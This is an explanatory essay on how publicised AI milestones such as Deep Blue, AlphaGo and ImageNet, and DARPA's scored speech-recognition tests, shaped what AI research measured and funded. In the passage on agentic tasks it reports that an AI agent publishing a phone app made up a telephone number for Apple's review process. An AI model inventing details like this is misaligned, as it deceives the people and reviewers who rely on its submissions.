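# How showcase milestones shape which AI capabilities get measured and funded

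## What is a showcase milestone, and what is it said to have done to AI research?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tested their programs on games since the 1950s, first draughts and chess, and later backgammon, Go, poker and video games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, calls games a favourite test-bed in the field and repeats an old comparison of chess and Go to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics research. A few of these tests became public events. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in front of a paying audience in New York. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Other events had no human opponent. Teams raced driverless cars across a desert or competed to label photographs with the fewest mistakes.

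A *showcase milestone* is a publicly staged or widely publicised AI result, usually a win over people or rivals, that its makers or the press present as a sign of general progress. Critics say these events drew researchers and money towards tasks with fixed rules, a clear score and an opponent to beat, and that other abilities went unmeasured as a result. If the critics are right, people who forecast AI or test it for danger are working from a record skewed towards such tasks.

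### Milestones, competitions and benchmarks

In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) distinguish between benchmarks, milestone challenges and competitions, which news reports tend to conflate. They define a benchmark as a set of test cases that poses different challenges, ideally every type that a program will meet in use. A milestone challenge is a single problem in one environment under stated constraints, and solving it advances the state of the art only in a narrow area. A competition may contain many challenges, but its organisers have to choose a rule for naming a winner, and any rule will favour some approaches and tempt entrants to tailor their programs to it.

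The distinction matters because the three support different conclusions. Volz and Naujoks call the victories over professional players very impressive but find little in them that would help another researcher choose a method. A winning system usually combines several interacting components and needs expensive computers and large datasets. Often there is no similar system to compare it with, so outsiders can't tell which component was responsible for the win. The human and the machine also play through different interfaces, which makes it hard to judge whether the match was fair.

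Outside games, "benchmark" has a slightly different meaning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines it as one or more datasets plus a metric, adopted by a community of researchers as a shared way to compare methods. The metric turns performance into a single number, and the system with the best number is the "state of the art".

ImageNet plays several of these parts. It is a large collection of labelled photographs, a benchmark for programs that recognise objects, and the basis of an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. The competition became what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls a "striking showcase" for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A good score on ImageNet shows how well a program recognises objects in certain photographs. It becomes a showcase milestone when somebody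 cites it as progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues object to that step on grounds of *construct validity*, which is how far a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. They argue that a finite list of picture categories cannot represent vision in general.

### One match in detail

The May 1997 rematch between Kasparov and Deep Blue had all the features that make a task easy to stage. The laws of chess define which moves are legal and when a game is over. *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the machine, says the two sides played six games under standard tournament time controls. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, so a reader who knew no chess could understand the final score of 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov was the human reference point. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives his rating before the match as 2820, the highest of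 his career, on a scale that ranks players by their results against one another.

Kasparov also created drama by taking off his watch at the start of each game and putting it back on when he thought the game was over, and the commentators watched for this. The auditorium held up to 500 people, most of whom paid $25 a game, and five of the six games sold out. IBM had prepared a press room for 90 but accredited more than 300 journalists. The prize fund was $1.1 million, and IBM estimated that it had received $500 million of free publicity.

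Chess is a *bounded task*, with fixed rules, a limited set of actions and a definite end. It is also a *verifiable task*, because anyone can check the result easily and reliably. But a result that is easy to check can still be hard to interpret. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists, thought Kasparov had played the better chess. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. IBM had also paid for a match with the champion instead of playing the qualifying matches. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that Deep Blue could compete with Kasparov but had not yet shown that it could beat the other leading grandmasters, and they ranked the feat far below the real-world problems that AI researchers were trying to solve.

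### The main events

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, chess | IBM's computer won 3.5–2.5 |
| 2004–2007 | Driverless races run by DARPA, a US defence research agency | No vehicle finished in 2004; five completed a desert course in 2005 and six an urban one in 2007 |
| 2011 | Watson on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | IBM's question-answering system beat two former champions |
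| 2012 | ImageNet competition | A neural network won with about 15% errors, against 26% for the runner-up |
| 2016 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, Go | Google DeepMind's program won 4–1 |
| 2017–2019 | Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI's programs beat a professional one-on-one in 2017 and the world champion team in 2019 |
| 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level |

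The mathematical result differs from the rest because there was a human standard but no match. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's essay, reports that both companies' systems scored 35 points out of 42 at the Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced several mathematical innovations, is even less like a chess match because it has no opponent or audience, though its results are still easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check, and gives as a simple example the search for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size.

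### The claim, link by link

The charge against showcase milestones is a chain of three statements, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that a showcase milestone changes what researchers work on and what funders pay for. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made this complaint within weeks of Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. He suspected that people in big companies found it easier to justify chess as publicity than as research. The Computer History Museum reports that the investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victory at Go China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led the country to put billions of dollars into AI. The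 museum's account gives the claim less support in the case of chess, because it describes chess programs as largely irrelevant to the rest of AI by the time Deep Blue won.

The second link is measurement, as researchers adopt a scored version of the celebrated task and use the score to show that one method beats another. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language and argued that benchmarks steer progress as well as measure it, because record scores bring recognition. In language research, the most popular tenth of the datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Many benchmarks also quickly neared *saturation*, the point at which top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them.

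A review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), reports a related argument from Koch and Peterson that if scientists can publish in the best venues only by setting a record, the safe choice is to make a small improvement to a proven method. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and profit from them. These are serious criticisms of benchmarks, but scores could steer a field without any public event, so the connection between the first link and the second is a weak point in the chain.

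The third link, on this view, is that forecasters and safety testers who use the measurements overlook whatever the scores leave out. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on benchmarks, which favour tasks that testers can specify precisely, grade automatically and run cheaply and quickly. Scores may overstate a system's ability, because a task precise enough to test is also precise enough to train for, or understate it when a capable system fails for a trivial reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors.

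Critics say the abilities that the scores leave out are mostly open-ended, agentic or social. An *open-ended task* is one whose goal, method or standard of success nobody has fully specified beforehand. Running a small shop is an example, because the shopkeeper decides what to stock, what to charge and how much profit to give up for customers' goodwill, and there is no set rule for judging whether the shop has succeeded. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run such a shop in an office, with real customers and money.

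An *agentic task* requires an AI to take many self-directed steps, using tools in an environment that responds to its actions. Kapoor and colleagues tested an AI agent on one such task, publishing a phone app. The agent had to write a simple app, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. It also made up a telephone number for the review process. A conventional coding test would have covered only the writing of the app.

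*Social competence* is the ability to cooperate, negotiate, persuade, and respond well to people over time. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give an example from heavy traffic in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. One driver needs to cross several lanes, and a second driver is willing to make room, but only if the first will move on and not stay in the gap. Both gain if the first driver can credibly promise to move on. Chess players can't both gain from a promise like this, because chess is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

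### Two rival explanations

One rival account explains researchers' choice of these tasks by how easy they are to score, without reference to publicity. Wei gives the fullest version, listing five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei says that virtually every popular benchmark of the previous ten years had the first four, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that a system learns well from practice when it can start again, make many attempts and be rewarded for the good ones.

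For games there is a mathematical version of the argument. Let *A* be the table of payoffs to the first player in a two-player zero-sum game, and let *x* and *y* be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. The minimax theorem states that

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> *x*ᵀ*Ay* = *v*.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least *v* whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can keep that average from exceeding *v*. The strategies that achieve this form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and standard methods compute them efficiently from the payoff table. "Playing well" therefore has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on who the opponent is. Games in which the players partly share interests have no such general guarantee.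 Dafoe and colleagues suggest that zero-sum games may have received so much attention because they are tractable in this way.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) says that zero-sum games are more exciting, with a clear winner and loser, and also easier to benchmark and analyse. Games alone can't show which of these better explains researchers' interest, because a clear winner both pleases the audience and makes scoring easy. Coding exercises take little work to score but are dull to watch, so if researchers took them up as readily as Go, ease of scoring is the better explanation. A public debate is exciting but takes a lot of work to judge, so a staged success there that brought in new money and new tests would be evidence for publicity. A surge of work on Go would also support the publicity explanation if it began after March 2016, rather than being under way by 2014,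 and if equally scorable games without a famous match had no such surge.

The other rival account is that the events revealed progress that was coming anyway. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the usual rate. The largest jump it noted, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress and coincided partly with a change of hardware. This would fit with the 1997 match having made little difference to the pace of computer chess. However, the list covers programs on standard hardware, and Deep Blue ran on its own chips, so the ratings cannot show whether Deep Blue was ahead of the trend. Schaeffer and Plaat report that most of the computer chess community had not expected it to win yet.

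A smooth curve through the date of an event supports this second rival explanation, and a lasting change of slope afterwards would count against it. But the curve shows only how fast programs improved. A minister or company director who had never looked at a rating list could learn of ten years' steady progress from one match on the evening news, and shift funding as a result. Testing the first link therefore requires comparing what researchers and funders did before and after the event.

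## Did chess narrow AI research?

The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argued in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess shaped AI research much as the fruit fly shaped genetics. Geneticists adopted the fly partly because it was easy to keep in a laboratory. Because it suited some questions better than others, research on inheritance flourished while embryology, the study of how organisms develop, fell behind. Ensmenger argued that chess similarly favored one method, deep search through possible moves, which won tournaments and drew researchers away from methods with wider uses. Work on the fly gave geneticists new theory, but Ensmenger thinks chess gave AI researchers very little.

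AI researchers compared chess to *Drosophila* long before historians did, though the origin of the comparison is unclear. Ensmenger attributes it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who used it in 1965 to defend the expensive computer time his chess program took up at a physics institute in Moscow. McCarthy was less sure, recalling in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI* (McCarthy, 1990) that Kronrod "may have used it" against complaining physicists, probably in 1966, during a year-long telegraph match between the Moscow institute and Stanford University. In both accounts, the comparison seems to have begun as a defense of using computer time for chess.

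### Two designs for a chess program

Well before that match, the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to build a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He hoped that a solution would help with more important problems, such as translation, logical deduction and the routing of telephone calls. Chess was a good place to start because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and most people think that playing it well takes thought.

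Perfect play was impractical because there were too many possible games to check. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 1,000 ways to play one move by White and one by Black, and 10<sup>120</sup> ways to play a 40-move game. A machine that checked one game every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate which side is ahead. Shannon's sample formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves. It subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White.

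Shannon's "type A" program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, scores the final positions and works backwards, choosing the move that leads to the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. This procedure is called *minimax*. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The last column of the table below gives Shannon's results, and the individual scores are made up to fit them.

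| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | 0 | −7 |
| C | +4 | +3 | −6 | −6 |

Move C could bring White +4, but only if Black blunders. White does best to play A, which guarantees at least +1.

A refinement called *alpha-beta pruning* finds the same move with less work. Suppose the program scores the positions row by row, from left to right. After the first row, it has found that White can get +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B can't be worth more than −7, and the program skips the other two replies. The first two replies to C both score above +1, so the program has to score the third as well. In all, it scores seven positions instead of nine. If it had scored Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five.

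The saving grows quickly with depth. With *b* moves available at every turn and a search *d* turns deep, plain minimax scores *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions. When *d* is even, alpha-beta scores only 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 of them if it always tries the best moves first. These formulas give nine and five for the small table, and 729 million and about 54,000 for 30 moves a turn and three moves by each side. Real programs fall between the two, because the best order isn't known before the search. Ensmenger credits this refinement of minimax to Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw in 1958, and adds that several other people, including McCarthy, appear to have invented it at about the same time.

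Shannon predicted that a type A program, which searches every move to a fixed depth, would be "both slow and a weak player". Looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes a move, even at a microsecond per position. The program would also stop in bad places, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for a single turn. Shannon's "type B" program would follow captures and checks until the position settled down, and would use a separate test to decide which moves to consider. People play more like this. Shannon cited an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, asked to think aloud, considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

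Ensmenger treats type B as the design that imitated human thought and uses "minimax" as a name for type A. In Shannon's paper, both designs use minimax and differ in which branches they explore. Shannon favoured type B's selective search mainly because it saves time, and warned against designing the program "in our own image". Because a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, Shannon thought it should calculate more than a person does. Programmers who later relied on calculation were therefore not abandoning a plan of Shannon's to model the mind.

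### Why exhaustive search won

Much of type A's appeal was practical. It was easy to understand and program, and in 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a working version, Microchess, into 1,024 bytes of memory. Its parts were largely independent, so a hobbyist could adjust the scoring formula without breaking the rest. It also played better on faster computers without any new ideas. Ensmenger describes this gain as linear, which is true of the number of positions examined but not of the search depth. By Shannon's figures, a full search needs about a thousand times the work to see one more move by each side. Still, hardware improved so steadily that the programs kept getting stronger.

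Selective programs sometimes threw out good moves. According to *AI as Sport*, programmers gave up early selection in about 1969 and let the computer examine everything, which made their programs play better. The success of Chess 4.0, the North American computer champion of 1973, convinced most of them that this approach was better. Some selection remained. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page describes today's programs as closer to type A with some features of type B, and McCarthy added a footnote to the 1997 review after hearing that Deep Blue itself discarded some moves deep in its search.

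Research within computer chess did narrow, and people working in the field said so at the time. At a 1991 conference panel, published as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Robert Levinson observed that exhaustive search had been so successful that "little else has been tried". His own program, Morph, was an exception. It looked only one turn ahead and judged positions by patterns learned from its own games. Jonathan Schaeffer complained on the same panel that programmers preferred making a move generator 10% faster to building programs that could learn.

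### What chess had that other games lacked

Ensmenger attributes the success of chess over its rivals in AI research to what players had already built around the game. Clear rules don't explain it, because draughts, Nim and Go have them too, and AI researchers tried all three. Chess notation had turned centuries of play into data that programmers could feed to a machine, and the game also had standard openings and endgame puzzles for testing it. Tournament players had numerical ratings, so programmers could compare a program with people at any level. Tournaments had rules for settling disputes, and players who competed by post were used to opponents they couldn't see. Chess also had prestige. Shannon and Alan Turing were keen amateurs, and employers in the 1950s and 1960s looked for chess players when they hired programmers.

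Some of this supports the view that researchers choose tasks because they are easy to score. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, said it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis in language research was an improvement, whereas chess gave precise answers. Tony Marsland thought other AI researchers should do the same, and suggested competitive tests for translation systems and theorem provers. But draughts is just as easy to score, so the fame of chess must also have helped it do better than draughts.

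AI researchers used that fame to their advantage. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on AI in which he mocked its chess programs, one of which had recently lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dreyfus, who had never claimed to play well, lost badly, and a newsletter for AI researchers announced that "the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". As Ensmenger points out, the result had no bearing on Dreyfus's argument, but researchers widely used it to deflect criticism. The Cold War added to the appeal of matches between American and Soviet programs.

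Ensmenger says these displays were especially valuable when the Lighthill report, a critical British review of AI, led to funding cuts. He wrongly dates this to the late 1970s; the report came out in 1973. The telegraph match and the Dreyfus game took place several years before the report, so researchers cannot have begun staging matches to win back funding they lost because of it.

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The Deep Blue team collected the money in the summer of 1997 (Peterson 1997, *Science News*). In Ensmenger's view, the Fredkin Prize hastened the "narrow focus on building machines that could defeat people". The prize may have encouraged programmers to keep that focus, but they had settled on exhaustive search years before it existed.

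### Deep Blue and the racing flies

Deep Blue ran an exhaustive search on purpose-built hardware. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the 1997 machine as a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chess-only chips. (The history on IBM's website gives 32 processors.) A general-purpose computer might need 40,000 instructions to do one chip's work on a single position, and each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At full speed, the 480 chips would have searched about a billion. IBM's figure for the whole machine is 200 million, so much of that capacity apparently went unused. Hsu thought anyone willing to pay could build a machine more than a hundred times faster from the same chips.

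Some of the skill came from data. Hsu had told the 1991 panel that advice from strong players often failed to improve Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, and sometimes made it worse because of the players' prejudices. He preferred to tell the program which features of a position mattered and to set most of their weights using statistics from recorded games. This was a modest form of machine learning, although critics described the program as the opposite of learning.

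IBM took Deep Blue apart straight after the match. The 1997 version had played only six games, all against one opponent, which was too few for a rating. Ensmenger writes that IBM never explained how it worked to the satisfaction of other researchers. Hsu's article shows that IBM did not keep everything secret, but without the machine nobody could repeat the result or test it against another grandmaster. AI researchers did not rush to follow up the result either. The computer scientist Drew McDermott noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that many people were hurrying to declare that the victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

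McCarthy's review, published the following month, joked about breeding fruit flies for racing and listed human methods that the programmers had given up. People consider only promising moves. They also reason by analogy, so they don't have to work out again why a move fails when they meet a similar position. And they divide the board into regions, study each separately and then consider how the regions affect one another. An early Soviet program had used analogy, but by 1997 the leading programs were rejecting the same bad moves millions of times. To show what these programs lacked, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as before but programs would be unable to search deeply.

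Eight years before the match, McCarthy complained in a draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), that sport and commerce were overshadowing research. He wrote that the tournament calendar encouraged people to plan one to three years ahead, and that both competitors and manufacturers had reason to keep their improvements secret. The many new ideas of the 1950s and 1960s had given way to attention to detail and more powerful hardware.

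McCarthy proposed a different kind of contest. In the 1989 draft, judges would choose critical positions and see which program found the answer after examining the fewest positions. The 1997 review suggests tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines. McCarthy evidently accepted rules, scores and opponents, but he objected that the tournaments of the day rewarded the strongest play, however much computing it took. He thought a scientist would want to reward the most economical play.

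### How much of AI was chess?

Ensmenger has much weaker evidence for his larger claim that chess shaped the whole of AI, particularly in the 1970s. He points to hundreds of academic papers, thousands of programs and the many chessboards on the covers of AI textbooks. He also notes that other researchers had cited "Skill in Chess", a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, more than 981 times. But the article was about how people play, so its citations mostly reflect the influence of chess on psychology. Ensmenger gives no totals to compare these figures with. He also doesn't calculate what share of papers at the main AI conferences were about chess in each decade, which would be a proper test of his claim.

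People who worked on chess programs remembered a shortage of money and respect. Wilkins found it notable that chess had produced so many results "considering the lack of funding". McCarthy described a student who studied how to recognise complex patterns by writing a program that found forced checkmates. A manager at the defence agency DARPA agreed that the work was worthwhile but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support". American officials at the time had to worry about a senator who gave out a mock award for wasteful public spending. According to McCarthy, many people dismissed anything involving chess as frivolous unless the publicity justified it.

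These witnesses had an interest in saying that chess deserved more, and some evidence points the other way. *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson, 1989), a magazine report on Deep Thought, described the American defence department as using chess in the arms race. McCarthy suspected that Deep Thought had escaped criticism partly because it showed off special-purpose hardware, which was then in fashion. If he was right, officials may have funded the project more for its hardware than for its chess.

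Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that chess had fallen from a prominent place in AI research to "a peripheral area". Ensmenger cites the article for their regret that chess programmers had found such a powerful method so early. The article is good evidence that exhaustive search took over computer chess, but it counts against the idea that computer chess then took over AI. It doesn't show how prominent chess was in AI research in the 1970s.

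Researchers also worked on other kinds of AI in those years. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot that planned its own route around obstacles. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections by applying several hundred rules taken from specialists. Ensmenger himself contrasts chess programs, which contained very little expert knowledge, with systems like MYCIN that depended on it. Chess may have taken talent and computer time from other research, but it did not stop researchers from pursuing quite different methods.

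IBM's history also suggests that chess did not guarantee funding. McCarthy wrote in a 1989 draft that between 1956 and 1959 the company produced the first full-board chess program, a program that proved geometry theorems, and experiments in machine learning. It then shut down its AI research, including chess, and did nothing that it called AI until 1983. McCarthy attributed this to office politics and an executive's fear that the public would find AI threatening, though he acknowledged that a historian might correct the details.

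### Did the work produce general methods?

Even Schaeffer, one of the harshest critics on the 1991 panel, listed some lasting results. One was *iterative deepening*, in which a program searches one turn ahead, then two, then three, and uses each result to choose which moves to try first in the next search. With 30 possible moves a turn, all the shallower searches together add less than 4% to the work of a full search at the final depth. Trying better moves first also lets alpha-beta pruning skip more positions, and the program has a move ready whenever its time runs out. Researchers could use the same method on search problems unrelated to chess. Wilkins added two other techniques to the list, computing a complete database of positions and "chunking", or grouping details into larger units.

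A second panel, in 1998, asked whether game-playing techniques were useful for anything except games. *AI Game-Playing Techniques* (Nau, 1999) reports mixed answers. Early work on alpha-beta had helped to establish a theory of heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb), which researchers then applied in many parts of AI. Schaeffer was disappointed by later work. Because playing strength depended so closely on search depth, programmers had spent disproportionate effort on tiny efficiency gains that were of little use outside games. David Fotland, who wrote a Go program, pointed out that search was the smallest part of most game programs and that most of the labour went into game-specific knowledge.

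The panel's best examples of useful work came from games other than chess. Schaeffer's draughts program needed new ways of storing and retrieving information on many processors at once, and biologists were using these methods in DNA sequencing. Gerald Tesauro's learning program for backgammon had inspired work on controlling lifts and scheduling jobs for the space shuttle. Planning methods from a bridge program had been used in manufacturing. Like chess, all these games have fixed rules and a winner. The examples therefore fit Ensmenger's criticism of exhaustive search fairly well, but they count against the view that games as such led researchers astray.

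An audience member asked whether it would have been better to develop the methods directly on practical problems. The panellists answered that practical problems involve so much detail that researchers can spend enormous amounts of time on work unrelated to their research. They also admitted that games had caught their imagination in the first place and attracted far more public attention.

### What Go changed

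Ensmenger wrote five years before AlphaGo, when the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. Researchers had long hoped that Go would force them to find better ideas. A Go position allows up to 361 moves, compared with about 40 in chess, so exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical. A 1990 book on computer chess ended with a part titled "A New Drosophila for AI?", and both of its chapters were about Go, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Computers Chess and Cognition* page. Wilkins told the 1991 panel that a successful Go program would have to plan, pursue goals and reason visually, and would encourage machine learning.

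They were right that Go needed new methods, but only partly right about which ones. McCarthy had thought it "absolutely necessary" for a Go program to divide the board into regions. AlphaGo instead used neural networks, trained to suggest moves and judge positions, to guide a selective search, which made it a type B program in Shannon's terms.

AlphaGo's victory counts against the view that games were a dead end for AI, but it is largely consistent with Ensmenger's position. He argued that the problem was less chess itself than the way exhaustive search had redefined it, and suggested that choosing Go early on might have sent the field in a very different direction. That suggestion is doubtful, because AlphaGo depended on neural networks and computing power that nobody had in 1970. Researchers who chose Go then might have produced little more than weak programs for decades.

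Computer chess revived as a research subject in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Ensmenger had earlier contrasted computer chess with fruit-fly research, which stagnated once the mapping of chromosomes became routine and revived when geneticists brought wild flies into the laboratory to study whole populations. Computer chess, he wrote, "had no such second act". Writing in *Science* in 2018, Kasparov called chess a "Drosophila of reasoning" and said that the dominance of machines had not ended its role as a laboratory of cognition. Schaeffer had predicted in 1991 that the defeat of the world champion would help to restore chess as an ideal place to experiment with the basic problems of AI.

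According to Ensmenger, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected more broadly that AI researchers were too attached to games of any kind and should have been building machines that deal with the physical world. The success of Go does not answer this objection, and Wilkins conceded much of it even while recommending Go. He told the panel that games are a poor setting for studying communication or the use of sensors, and that practical work forces researchers to cope with noise, failed actions and unfamiliar events, all of which a chess programmer can ignore.

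## Why did research funders turn to scored competitions?

Speech recognition systems have to handle the noise and unfamiliar events that Wilkins said a chess programmer could ignore, because people cough, run their words together and speak with different accents. In the 1980s, speech recognition became one of the first branches of AI in which an American funder organised research around a common test. The officials who set up the test had inherited some 20 years of suspicion about speech researchers' promises.

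### Glamour and deceit

The most damaging critic was John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor. In 1966 he produced a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation for the American National Academy of Sciences. Three years later, in a much ruder letter to an acoustics journal, he compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor", and that offering to cut the cost of soap by 10% would not attract money from careless funders.

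*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research through archives and 45 interviews, some with the officials who introduced scoring. Koch and Peterson conclude that Pierce's criticism left computational linguistics with little American funding between 1970 and 1986, apart from one attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict on much of AI. He objected that methods that solved small puzzles failed on larger problems because the number of combinations to search grew too fast. British officials responded mainly by cutting grants. A funder that distrusts demonstrations can stop funding the work, so these criticisms do not by themselves explain why DARPA turned to scored competitions.

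DARPA's early funding habits help explain why funders turned to scored competitions. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing research from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding "people, not projects". The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades after that sent leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher, recalled that 20 or 30 grant-holders would meet to help the agency plan its next projects. When DARPA had to show that the work was relevant to defence, its staff found the researchers' justifications so weak that they wrote their own.

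Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge what they were paying for. Grant-holders kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another, according to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote. Managers looked for clues in a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness", so they could easily mistake a good talk for a good system.

### From a shared task to a score

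In 1985 Allen Sears, a naval commander who managed DARPA's speech programme on a small budget, proposed a way to measure what the agency was getting for its money. The scheme was in use by 1988.

1. DARPA set every laboratory the same task, which was to transcribe spoken sentences about managing a fleet, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. Texas Instruments recorded people reading the sentences. The organisers released about half of the recordings for developing systems and reserved the rest for tests.
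3. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory with no entry of its own, chose the test recordings and sent them out before each meeting.
4. A program compared each system's transcript with the correct one and counted the mistakes.
5. The laboratories met to report their scores and explain their methods.

Researchers call this arrangement the *common task framework*, which combines a shared task, shared data, a hidden test set and automatic scoring. Koch and Peterson add that the winner would get the grant. The tests did not decide every award, even if they may have been meant to. BBN, a Massachusetts research company that did well in the tests, held a DARPA contract from April 1985 to July 1989, according to the title page of its final report (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*). It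 had therefore been funded for almost two years when the first test took place. The scores came too late to justify the spending, though the promise of measurement may have helped to do so.

Sears also presented the programme as a cooperative effort rather than a contest. According to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1986), the proceedings of a workshop in Palo Alto, he called cooperation the essence of the programme and told the groups to adopt whatever worked, regardless of who had invented it. He also praised a recent demonstration at Carnegie Mellon and reminded everyone that the final goal was "a relevant demonstration of results". At first, then, scoring supplemented demonstrations rather than replacing them.

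### The tests of 1987 and 1988

The first test involved two laboratories with different ideas about speech. At Carnegie Mellon, Raj Reddy's team relied on expert knowledge. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987) describes how the team studied pictures of speech sounds to find features that distinguished one sound from another, and built the system's word list with more than 150 pronunciation rules. One rule, for example, allowed two pronunciations of the end of "Columbia".

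BBN used a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as the output of a series of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Each move between states has a probability, as does each noise a state can produce. The computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, then uses them to find the word sequence most likely to have produced new speech.

In Koch and Peterson's account, BBN narrowly won in 1987, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical method won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build the BBN system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering".

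The official records make the first result much less clear. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports that BBN transcribed 100 sentences spoken by four people whose voices its system had already learned. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon transcribed 100 other sentences spoken by ten people who were new to its system, which is harder. Each laboratory could use its own scoring software, according to *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987). Both laboratories also had the full list of sentences from which Pallett drew the test, so only the recordings were new to their systems. In some cases they had fitted their grammars, the rules for which words may follow which, to that list. DARPA's proceedings describe the March test as a dress rehearsal, which seems fair.

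The organisers soon corrected much of this. Pallett's bureau wrote standard scoring software for a second round in October 1987, and in June 1988 every laboratory received the same 300 sentences, read by 12 people. The 1988 result is better evidence, although by then Carnegie Mellon had its own hidden Markov system, Sphinx. Kai-Fu Lee, who later called AlphaGo's victory China's "Sputnik moment", built it as a doctoral student.

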